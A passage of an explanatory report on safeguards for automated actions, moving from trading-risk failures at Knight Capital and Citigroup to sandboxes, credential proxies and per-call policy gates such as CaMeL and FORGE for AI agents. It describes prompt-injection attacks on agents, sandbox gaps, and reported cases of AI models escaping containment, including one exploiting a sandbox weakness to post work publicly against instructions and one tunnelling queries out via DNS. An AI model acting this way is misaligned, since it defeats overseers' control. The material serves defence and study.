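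The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which began sending small orders to the market without tracking whether it had bought or sold enough. From 212 customer orders, the router produced millions of orders and 4 million executions in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in 80 stocks and about $3.15 billion of unwanted short sales in 74 others.

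Knight checked customers' orders before they entered the router, but the 212 orders were genuine, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have shown the problem very quickly.

Knight also lacked an automatic cap on its total exposure. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block anything. Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions without showing the limits or raising an alarm, so staff had to remember each limit and notice when a position exceeded it. A cap would also have needed to add purchases and sales together, because subtracting one from the other would have given a net position of only about $350 million, when the firm held positions totaling $6.65 billion.

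Staff had a chance to find the fault before trading began. Starting at about 8 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no clear procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system from the market. Having one might have saved a good deal of money, because the firm was losing about $10 million a minute.

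The chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not state that its checks complied. The SEC found that this omission was an unintentional drafting error and that he believed the checks were adequate. A correctly worded certificate would probably have changed little, because Knight had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned when it did the reviews behind the certificate. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

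### Citigroup in 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order system had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created sell orders in 349 stocks worth a total of $444 billion.

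The trader did check a figure on the screen that normally showed the basket's value. But a data feed was unavailable, and the system had substituted a price of −1 for each unit. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million.

The system had two kinds of check. A hard block cancels an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block produces a warning, which the trader can dismiss. The basket set off 711 alerts in a single window that displayed 18 at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 of them as hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling through the list. The table shows what happened to the money after that.

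| Stage | Effect | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | No orders have reached the market | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | Stop 58 orders | $196 billion |
| The trader overrides the soft blocks and confirms the basket | Stops nothing | $196 billion |
| The trading algorithm receives the basket | Rejects 7 orders because of missing data and closed markets | $189 billion |
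| Automatic checks during trading | Suspend 242 orders | About $26 billion |
| The trader cancels the basket after 14 minutes | Stops the rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

In London, Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket of orders. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concluded that such a block in London would have prevented the incident. London's hard blocks applied only to individual stocks, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The orders in the basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed.

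London did have a soft block on the basket's total, at $100 million. The basket triggered it, but the warning didn't give the basket's value because market data was missing. The warning therefore couldn't correct the figure the trader had checked, which missing data had also made less reliable. The final confirmation window showed the correct total of about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

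Another check suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. At 5% the check would have suspended more orders. Staff also missed 284 alerts about unusually large orders, partly because the usual monitoring team was on leave and the team covering for it normally watched clients' orders. By the time the trader discovered the mistake, an index of European shares had fallen about 4% from its previous close. The incident cost Citigroup $48 million, and UK regulators later fined it nearly £62 million.

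### Whether a separate party would have stopped the orders

In both cases the decider and the executor belonged to one firm. Knight's customers chose the original 212 trades, but Knight's router generated the millions of extra orders, and Knight sent them to the market through its own exchange memberships. Citigroup had decided which of its blocks were soft, meaning that the trader could override them.

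Two companies provide little check on each other when they belong to the same group and rely on the same system. Citigroup's Frankfurt company had outsourced its monitoring and management system for algorithmic trading to the group's London company, according to *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), an announcement by the German regulator BaFin. BaFin still held the Frankfurt company responsible and fined it nearly €13 million.

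An outside broker might well have stopped the Citigroup basket. If a hedge fund had sent $444 billion of orders to a broker that complied with Rule 15c3-5 and limited the fund to $4 billion, the broker would have refused most of them, and the fund's trader could not have overridden the refusal. Citigroup could have achieved the same result internally with a hard block like the one its New York desk had. Using a separate broker helps because the trader and the trader's managers can't omit or disable the block.

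Knight's case is different, because the fault lay inside the broker. Checks by another firm on the 212 incoming orders would have found nothing wrong. An outside party would have had to check the orders after they left Knight's router and cap the firm's total exposure. The exchanges received the orders from the router and executed them. Most of the orders were small, and Knight spread them over several trading venues, so a limit on order size would not have caught them. The exchanges had a similar problem with Citigroup, because its algorithm sold the basket in small slices across 13 countries.

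An earlier incident at Citigroup shows how a firm can get past an outside limit without intending to deceive. In May 2018, according to the PRA, a desk needed to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares of one company at the same closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a limit of €20 million per order. Staff treated this as a formatting problem, split the purchase into two orders below the limit and sent them. Only the first, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time. Nobody noticed until afterwards that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

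The separate party may also agree to raise the limit, as enforcement against brokers with outside customers suggests. In December 2014 Morgan Stanley paid $4 million to settle SEC charges over orders from Rochdale Securities, a small broker that traded through it. A Rochdale trader had fraudulently bought hundreds of millions of dollars of Apple shares in one day in October 2012. Morgan Stanley had set Rochdale's daily limit at $200 million, and the trader couldn't change it himself. But that day Morgan Stanley's staff raised it to $500 million and then to $750 million without finding out enough about why Rochdale needed the increases.

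Brokers earn money from customers' trades and may lose a good customer by refusing an order, but they also risk having to pay for a customer's losses. Enforcement cases can't show which incentive is usually stronger, because regulators publish the failures and nobody publishes a count of the bad orders that brokers refused. The cases do show that a separate broker needs a firm procedure for raising limits as well as the power to set them.

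### How the checks fail today

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, publishes the problems its examiners find each year. Its 2026 findings, in FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, include several that resemble the older cases:

- Brokers set limits too high for their type of business, or can't explain how they chose them.
- They raise a customer's limit during the day without proper approval, or don't make sure that it returns to its old level.
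- They leave certain types of order out of their price checks.
- They run several separate control systems and don't add up the results for each customer.
- They let an exchange set their financial limits, or use a supplier's tool without understanding how it works.

The second problem resembles what happened at Morgan Stanley, and also the price threshold that Citigroup raised during the pandemic and then forgot about. The third resembles a problem at Knight, where a price limit didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened. The fourth is shown in the second row of the table of caps above, where a $50 million limit becomes $250 million because five systems each apply it separately.

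The FINRA findings for 2025 were nearly the same. One change is that the 2026 version criticises brokers for letting exchanges set their limits, while the 2025 version mentioned only alternative trading systems (trading venues outside the exchanges). Neither list gives the number of firms with each problem, so the lists can't show whether compliance is improving. Most of the problems concern how people set, change and combine limits, and few concern software failing to enforce a properly set limit.

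FINRA also lists practices that work well. Firms can have temporary increases in limits expire automatically and test whether hard blocks actually stop orders. If one source of price data fails, the check can use another, such as the previous day's closing price, which would have helped at Citigroup. For soft blocks, FINRA recommends written steps for deciding whether to release an order, a record of the reasons and a separate review by a supervisor. These steps make it harder to dismiss 600 warnings with one click, though people who handle warnings all day may still stop reading them.

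### Orders from AI agents

The US checks already cover AI agents that trade through a broker. According to the SEC staff's answers, the rule applies to all orders, whether a trader enters them by hand or a computer generates them. The broker can calculate an order's price, size and total the same way whether the hedge fund's program follows a fixed formula or uses a language model, so the broker doesn't need to know which it is. Developers can put similar limits on an agent's other tool calls.

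The EU's markets regulator published a briefing for national supervisors on 26 February 2026 (ESMA, 2026). It covers pre-trade checks, testing and outsourcing, and touches on the growing use of AI in algorithmic trading. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any individual parameter of an order, even if humans also intervene. The definition excludes algorithms that only route orders or process completed trades.

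On that reading, an investment firm can't avoid the EU's checks by having an employee approve each order its AI agent drafts. If the agent chose the quantity, the firm still needs price collars, order limits and a kill function. This seems sensible after the Citigroup case, where a person confirmed the $196 billion basket and automatic checks stopped most of it. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, notes that ESMA's briefing isn't binding but advises trading firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

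The firm also has to decide which blocks its agent can override. Citigroup's soft blocks depended on the trader reading a warning and reconsidering. Like the warning about a payee's name, a soft block gives little protection if only a misled AI agent sees it, so only someone other than the agent should be able to override it.

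## Sandboxes that limit what a running tool can reach

A broker can tell almost everything an order to buy 10,000 shares at $50 will do by reading it, but an executor can tell much less from a coding agent's command. For example, `npm test` starts a software project's tests, which may run thousands of lines of code that neither the agent nor its user has read. Checking the command's text would not reveal a problem in that code. Developers therefore also run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a command can reach.

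### One command in Claude Code

Suppose one of the manufacturer's programmers uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the program that imports supplier invoices. An attacker has hidden code in a software package the project uses. When the agent runs `npm test`, that code tries to copy the programmer's login keys and send them to the attacker's server.

If the programmer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system enforces limits on the command and on every process it starts. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the defaults:

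- The command can change files in the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the programmer has added.
- It can read most files on the machine, including those that hold login keys.
- It has no direct connection to the network. Its traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which compares each address with a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty.

On Linux, an optional filter also blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without the filter, a command might get a program outside the sandbox to act for it.

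The hidden code can therefore read the login keys but can't send them to the attacker unless the programmer approves the unfamiliar address when Claude Code asks. The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, an agent could send out the keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for example by editing a start-up script or Claude Code's own settings so that its next command has wider access.

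Some things still leave the sandbox when the command ends. The text it printed goes back to the agent, and then to the company that runs the model. The files it changed stay in the project's folder. Somebody still has to review the code, because the hidden code could add a few lines to the invoice program that would run outside the sandbox once the manufacturer starts using the new version.

Claude Code's sandbox also has gaps that make it more convenient. It is off by default and covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and local programs that connect the agent to other tools run with the programmer's full access. If the computer lacks software that the sandbox needs, Claude Code normally runs commands without the sandbox.

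When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also ask to run it again outside. The programmer usually sees a prompt first. But Anthropic notes that a rule approving all `curl` commands, which transfer data over a network, also approves running them outside the sandbox. A programmer who wrote the rule to avoid prompts may not have realised this. A company can close these gaps with settings that its programmers can't override.

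### Containers, virtual machines and credentials

Developers can also put the whole agent inside a boundary, which restricts its file tools as well as its commands. A container gives a program its own files and network settings, but the program shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel may let the program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an attacker usually has to break through another layer to reach the host.

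Anthropic uses different methods for different products. Claude.ai uses gVisor, according to the software developer Willison (2026). gVisor puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the sandboxed code and the real kernel. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran its tools in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic said people disliked its effect on disk space, battery life and speed (quoted in Willison, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, 2026). The new version runs the virtual machine in the cloud, and an app on the user's computer fetches any files it needs.

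Strong walls don't protect a password if the agent has the password and a permitted way to send it out. A credential proxy solves this by keeping the password outside. Claude Code's web version uses one for Git, the standard tool for tracking and sharing changes to code:

1. The Git program in the sandbox sends its request to the proxy with a limited credential, made for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the request, for example to make sure that it changes only the permitted branch (a separate version of the code).
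3. The proxy adds the real access token and sends the request to GitHub, where the project is stored.

The agent never has the real token, so neither a bug nor an attacker can make it reveal the token. But the agent can still use the token's powers through the proxy. If the proxy added the token to every request without checking the branch, an attacker who controlled the agent could damage the project without stealing the token. Anthropic has since extended the idea to other services, and its *Configure cloud environments* describes secrets that cloud sessions can use but cannot read.

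### The invoice inside a sandbox

Suppose the manufacturer now runs its payment agent in a virtual machine. The agent has to read email and pay invoices, so the manufacturer allows connections only to its mail server and payment service. The fraudster's email misleads the agent. The table compares a sandbox that contains the payment login with one where a proxy holds it, assuming the proxy checks only the address.

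| What the misled agent tries | Login inside the sandbox | Login held by a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a customer list to an unknown server | Sandbox blocks it | Sandbox blocks it |
| Emails the payment login to the fraudster | Fraudster gets the login | Agent has no login to send |
| Emails the customer list to the fraudster | Fraudster gets the list | Fraudster gets the list |
| Pays €4,800 into the fraudster's account | Payment goes through | Payment goes through |

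The payment in the last row uses the right program, the right address and a valid login. Only the account number is wrong, and the sandbox has no record of the supplier's real one. A stronger virtual machine wouldn't change the result, because the agent can make the payment without escaping.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this limit to the level at which operating systems work. An operating system controls access to files, network connections and devices, so it can't detect that an agent is writing a file based on false information. The paper compares this to a network filter that can't detect a malicious database command inside ordinary web traffic. It proposes adding a layer that tracks where information came from, although it mostly argues for a design and compares it with others.

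InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its containment designs after failures involving connections it had allowed. Anthropic warns users that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever data the agent can read.

The manufacturer could have the proxy compare account numbers with its supplier list, much as the Git proxy checks the branch. The proxy would then be checking what the instruction means, which isolation alone doesn't do. Even without this check, the sandbox limits the damage, because the agent can't reach the payroll system or the factory's machines. At worst, the manufacturer loses whatever the agent's mailbox contains and whatever the payment service lets the agent spend, so it still needs the €20,000 monthly limit at the bank.

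### What developers have measured

Anthropic built its sandbox partly because people stop reading permission prompts. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the company's October 2025 announcement.

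The 84% figure measures interruptions, not how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, since most of a coding agent's commands are probably harmless. The better argument for sandboxing is that its limits apply equally to every command, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

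Anthropic divides the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It thinks better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Sandboxing mainly reduces the possible damage.

Developers have published less about the expense and delays that isolation causes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that stricter security for its research systems brought "great cost and delays", and that many jobs were still on hold in August while staff moved them to safer environments. OpenAI does give a figure for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is substantial, but this computing power is used to detect bad behaviour, not to run the sandbox.

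A sandbox's reliability depends partly on the agent inside it. OpenAI describes an evaluation in which a model improved a method for training small language models. The model was told to post the results only on the company's Slack, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were asked to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's request. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had failed to find a weakness and given up on submitting the results.

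This case involved conflicting instructions and a persistent model, but no attacker and no obviously harmful goal. It also shows why a sandbox's record can mislead. OpenAI's sandbox had the same weakness when earlier models used it, but those models hadn't found it. A company that had tested the sandbox only with them would have trusted it too much.

### How OpenAI contains its own models

OpenAI strengthened its containment after the July break-in at Hugging Face and a smaller failure on 20 September. In September, an agent working on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup can carry a message because it passes the requested name to an outside server, and the name can contain almost any text. The agent used such lookups to send questions to an outside chatbot.

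OpenAI's monitoring detected the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But stopping the job took about another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

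OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it doesn't think it can yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm during research. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

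OpenAI continually tests these layers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. However, these tests can reveal only the weaknesses that today's models can find, and the training is meant to produce a more capable model, which may find others.

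If containment fails, OpenAI can use a central system called Control Room to stop the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the process:

1. A monitoring model examines the agent's reasoning and actions. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or halts the job directly, depending on the risk.
2. To halt a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
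3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The halt takes up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, which may briefly be out of date. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, so disabling Control Room also stops the models. The halt works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in their own program. This is close to Anderson's requirement that the system invoke the check every time.

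At the rate it was losing money, Knight Capital would have lost only about $6 million after deciding to stop if the halt had taken 35 seconds. But OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, and if each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions before such a halt was complete. Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo the actions it has already taken, and a program it has started might keep running.

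The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff could have 30 minutes after an urgent alert to establish that it was a false alarm before they had to pause the activity. OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Given the possible delay when staff decide, this automatic halt is at least as important as the speed of the switch.

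OpenAI relies less on isolation once a model starts doing ordinary work. Before a public release, employees use the model outside the research sandbox, which gives it access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on the model's training, filters and monitoring from then on. The manufacturer's payment agent also needs outside access, because it can't pay anyone from a machine with no connections.

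### When an outside provider runs the sandbox

A sandbox can enforce a refusal, because the operating system can block a connection however persuasive the agent's reasons are. But it has very little information about the purpose of an action. Usually no separate party is responsible for the sandbox either, so the manufacturer's programmers can exempt any useful tool that it blocks. At OpenAI, the safety advisory group and a committee of the foundation's board oversee containment decisions, but both are part of the same organisation.

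A company that rents out sandboxes can keep the isolation software up to date and turned on, so isolation doesn't depend on what each programmer has installed. The provider also has a reason to prevent escapes, because an agent that breaks out might reach other customers' data. It can also keep records outside the agent's reach. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists being unable to tell which tool call caused a failure among the main threats to systems of this kind.

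However, the customer usually still chooses which addresses the agent can reach, and may allow too many. The customer also has to send its files to the provider's computers. In a service such as Claude Code's web version, one company supplies both the model and the sandbox. The sandbox is outside the manufacturer's control, but no second company checks the one that supplies the model.

Responsibility would depend mainly on the contract, since a sandbox provider has no duty to refund unauthorised payments as a bank does under PSD2. The provider controls the boundary and can test it, so it could reasonably promise that the agent will reach only permitted addresses, and pay if the agent reaches others. It couldn't make a similar promise to stop the €4,800 payment, because that payment would go to a permitted address and look exactly like a genuine one.

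## Rules that test each tool call before it runs

A gate can catch the fraudulent €4,800 payment that a sandbox lets through, but it has to read the tool call and know something about the manufacturer's suppliers. Jin and colleagues describe the basic check in Agentao, their software for running agents, as a function with four inputs:

decision = D(tool, arguments, state, policy)

The decision is to allow the call, ask a person or deny it. In the invoice example, the tool is a payment function, and its arguments are an account number and an amount. The state includes what the agent has already spent this month, say €15,000. The policy contains the supplier register and the €20,000 monthly limit. The rules could allow a payment of €4,800 to the supplier's registered account, ask a person about €4,800 to an unknown account, and deny a payment of €48,000 to any account.

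The order of the rules matters too. Agentao applies some fixed safety rules before the ordinary ones. A broad permission also shouldn't cancel a restriction on a particular task. If the bookkeeper tells the agent to prepare this week's payments without sending them, a general permission to pay suppliers must not override that instruction.

### Why the policy sits outside the model

A policy written only into an agent's instructions can fail when the agent reads malicious text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had an email tool, files at several levels of secrecy and instructions not to leak data. The researchers asked it to summarise an outside document containing a planted demand for secret files as part of a "mandatory compliance audit". In all five trials, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker.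 When the researchers added FORGE, which checks each tool call before it runs, no secrets got out under any of the three policy settings they tried. The test had only five trials and used a small, older model (GPT-4.1-mini), but the reason for the difference is clear. Persuasive text can change what a language model does, but it has no effect on a rule in ordinary code.

Keeping the policy outside the agent also lets people edit the agent without weakening the checks. Companies often adjust an agent's tone and instructions, which *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) calls its "persona". Xi puts the persona and task execution in separate systems. A bridge between them checks approvals, keeps confidential data from leaving and logs what passes through. It can return a status such as "payment sent", but the underlying documents normally stay on the execution side.

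In a pilot on a platform for financial institutions, Xi tried five variations of the persona, and none required revalidating the execution side. But Xi also found that the persona didn't affect execution in an earlier build without the bridge, because nobody had connected the two. The bridge therefore mainly protects against someone connecting them later by accident.

A policy also checks only the calls that pass through it. FORGE intercepts tool calls and ordinary web requests, but an agent whose code opens a raw network connection can bypass it. If the manufacturer's agent can run any command on a machine that holds the payment login, a rule about the payment function gives very little protection. A sandbox can help by closing the other routes.

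Vetting tools in advance can't replace the check on each call. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of an email add-on whose code sends whatever text the model writes. One version includes written instructions to use a fixed template, and another includes instructions to copy a password into the message. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart. A gate that checks each call can detect the password just before the email is sent.

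### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is one of the most influential designs of this kind. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code line by line. *CaMeLoT*, a 2026 extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), describes how the original works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trustworthy, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never sees emails or documents.
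2. The interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in a set format, such as an account number.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

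Suppose the bookkeeper types "Pay Keller's latest invoice", where Keller is the supplier. The plan might look like this:

```
invoice = latest_invoice("Keller")
emails  = search_mail("Keller")
details = quarantined_model("Find account and amount", invoice, emails)
pay("Keller", details.account, details.amount)
```

The fraudster's email can't add a line to this plan, because the planning model never reads it. If the email also asks for the customer list, the quarantined model may fall for the request, but it has no way to send anything. The email can still change a value, so `details.account` may contain the fraudster's account number. The policy function has to catch that:

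```
pay(supplier, account, amount):
    refuse if the supplier's name did not come from the user
    refuse if account is not register[supplier]
    refuse if amount is above 5,000
    otherwise allow
```

The fraudster's account isn't the one in the register for Keller, so the interpreter blocks the payment. Keller's genuine account passes, even if the agent found it in an email, because it matches the register. The line about the supplier's name stops another registered supplier from redirecting the payment to itself by email.

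One of CaMeLoT's example rules is simpler and stricter, forbidding a transfer if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This would block the fraud, but also every invoice payment, since the amount always comes from the supplier. The manufacturer needs the register and the €5,000 cap to let the agent use outside information without trusting it completely, although they don't block small changes to the amount.

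The tags for permitted readers prevent a different kind of loss. If a plan attached the manufacturer's price list to an email, the policy could block the email unless the recipient was one of the list's permitted readers.

CaMeL leaves some gaps. Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. If a bookkeeper pastes a fraudster's text into her request, CaMeL trusts that text as if she had written it. Information can also escape indirectly. If a plan visits a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits. CaMeL also doesn't check what the agent tells people. A summary that repeats "Keller has new bank details" could lead someone to change the supplier register, and the policy would then approve the fraudster's account.

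### When one agent instructs another

Companies often divide work among several agents, and protecting each one with CaMeL isn't enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents, with a coordinating agent that could call a database agent and a notification agent. The researchers asked the system to summarise job applicants' details and send them to a colleague on Slack, and hid an instruction in the database to email the same details to an outside address.

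The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

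Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for values from outside sources. The receiving agent's planning model can't read these values. In a version of the AgentDojo benchmark adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is tiny, but the demonstration with Julie matters more than the average because attackers can choose the method that works. The researchers set no policies on the values in tool calls, so the results show whether an attack can add steps to a plan, but not whether it can replace one account number with another.

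### When permitted calls add up to harm

An agent may have permission to read the payroll file and to email suppliers. If it does one after the other, it may send everyone's salary to someone outside the company. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this a cumulative violation, because a checker can recognise it only by connecting the call with earlier events. A payment to a banned account is a local violation, which is visible in the call itself. When a person approves calls, highlighting an email's recipient helps them notice a banned address but doesn't show that the attachment came from the payroll file. A cumulative cap on trading orders also uses history, but it only requires adding up amounts, whereas catching the payroll leak requires tracking where information came from and where it is going.

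FORGE does this with an event graph, a record of every message, tool call and result and of which events may have influenced which. Its policies are in Datalog, a language for database rules. Adapted to the payroll example, the rule that FORGE's designers use for leaks looks roughly like this, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
untrusted(X) :- from_outside(X).
untrusted(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), untrusted(Y).
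secret(X)    :- confidential(X).
secret(X)    :- depends_on(X, Y), secret(Y).
deny(X)      :- external_email(X), untrusted(X), secret(X).
```

Suppose the agent reads the fraudster's message, then the payroll file, and then tries to email an outside address. The email depends on both an untrusted message and a secret file, so FORGE blocks it. The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so they cover influence that passes through any number of steps. They would still apply if the agent first summarized the payroll file and emailed only the summary. Datalog suits a gate because its evaluation always finishes and gives the same answer for the same facts.

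FORGE can't determine which parts of the conversation influenced a message the language model writes, so to be safe it assumes that everything so far did. This rule therefore also blocks a harmless email confirming a delivery date once the agent has read both the outside message and the payroll file.

Rules about past actions can require a step before a call, as well as forbid combinations of calls. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system of five agents that look up drug side effects. In each session, a supervisor had to give approval before an agent could query the US drug label database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none and still got all 15 answers right. In another case, FORGE stopped a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit.

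A gate that checks each call can't detect a call the agent never makes. If the manufacturer requires an entry in its accounts after every payment and the agent omits one, no single call breaks the rule. CaMeLoT handles this by checking CaMeL's whole plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states, and a program called a model checker explores every path through them. If some path ends without the entry, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries to correct the plan.

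Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that investigates security alerts and, for each rule, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven bad plans, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what kinds of rule CaMeLoT adds but is weak evidence of its accuracy. Some facts, such as who can currently open a shared file, are available only when the plan runs, so not every rule can be fully checked in advance. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 benchmark policies beforehand.

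### Turning history into a few records

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) models the agent and its gate as a finite-state machine. To avoid evaluating the full history at each call, it reduces each situation to a fixed list of records, each with a few possible values. The records include whether the current task permits the tool, where an argument came from, and whether the agent still needs the user's approval for something. The gate decides from these records alone, and its decision becomes part of the history for the next call.

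ActGov's policy has three parts. Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources that its task needs. Absolute bans apply to every task. Conditional rules require something extra, such as a person's approval, when the source of an argument is uncertain.

Because the records have a limited number of values, software can check every combination before anyone uses the policy. Nine records with three values each, for example, would give 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. A program called Z3 searches for a combination in which the policy would allow something a safety condition forbids. If Z3 finds one, a language model revises the policy and the search starts again. If none exists, the policy goes to administrators for review.

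### Where a language model comes back in

The proof covers what the policy does with the records, but a language model fills in some of them, including the record of where an argument came from. If the model wrongly records that the bookkeeper supplied the fraudster's account number, ActGov applies a proven policy to a false record and may allow the payment. CaMeL is stronger here because its interpreter, which is ordinary code, tracks sources.

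Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have the same problem in a clearer form. A language model writes the policy as a Python function, together with formal conditions on its inputs and outputs. A program verifier then tries to prove this statement:

{conditions on the inputs} policy function {conditions on the result}

For the manufacturer, it might prove that the function always returns "deny" for an account outside the register. But when the agent proposes an action, another language model reads the agent's text and extracts the account number that the function will test. If the text mentions both Keller's old account and the fraudster's new one, the model may extract the old account. The function will then correctly approve a payment to the old account, even though the agent is about to pay the new one.

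An example in VeriGuard's own prompt shows how this can go wrong. The sample text gives an email address for one recipient and only a name for the other, but the sample output contains addresses for both. A policy that permits only company addresses would then be checking a guessed address. The manufacturer could avoid this by having code copy the account number from the tool call, which already has a separate field for it. Miculicich and colleagues chose a language model because agents' data often lacks such structure.

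JevAct, the "decision gate" in *Think Before You Act* (2026), explicitly relies on probabilities for some of its checks. Ordinary code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. A small language model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a cancellation. JevAct treats the answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the model is 90% sure that the customer never confirmed, the answer still counts as "yes" and this check doesn't stop the call.

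This threshold avoids interrupting an agent that is usually right, but it would be a poor way to stop a fraud. JevAct also lets the next proposal run without a check after it has sent a call back twice, so an agent that kept proposing the fraudster's account would succeed on the third attempt. JevAct's designers wanted to correct honest mistakes in customer service, and they didn't test it against attackers.

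### Mistakes in the rules

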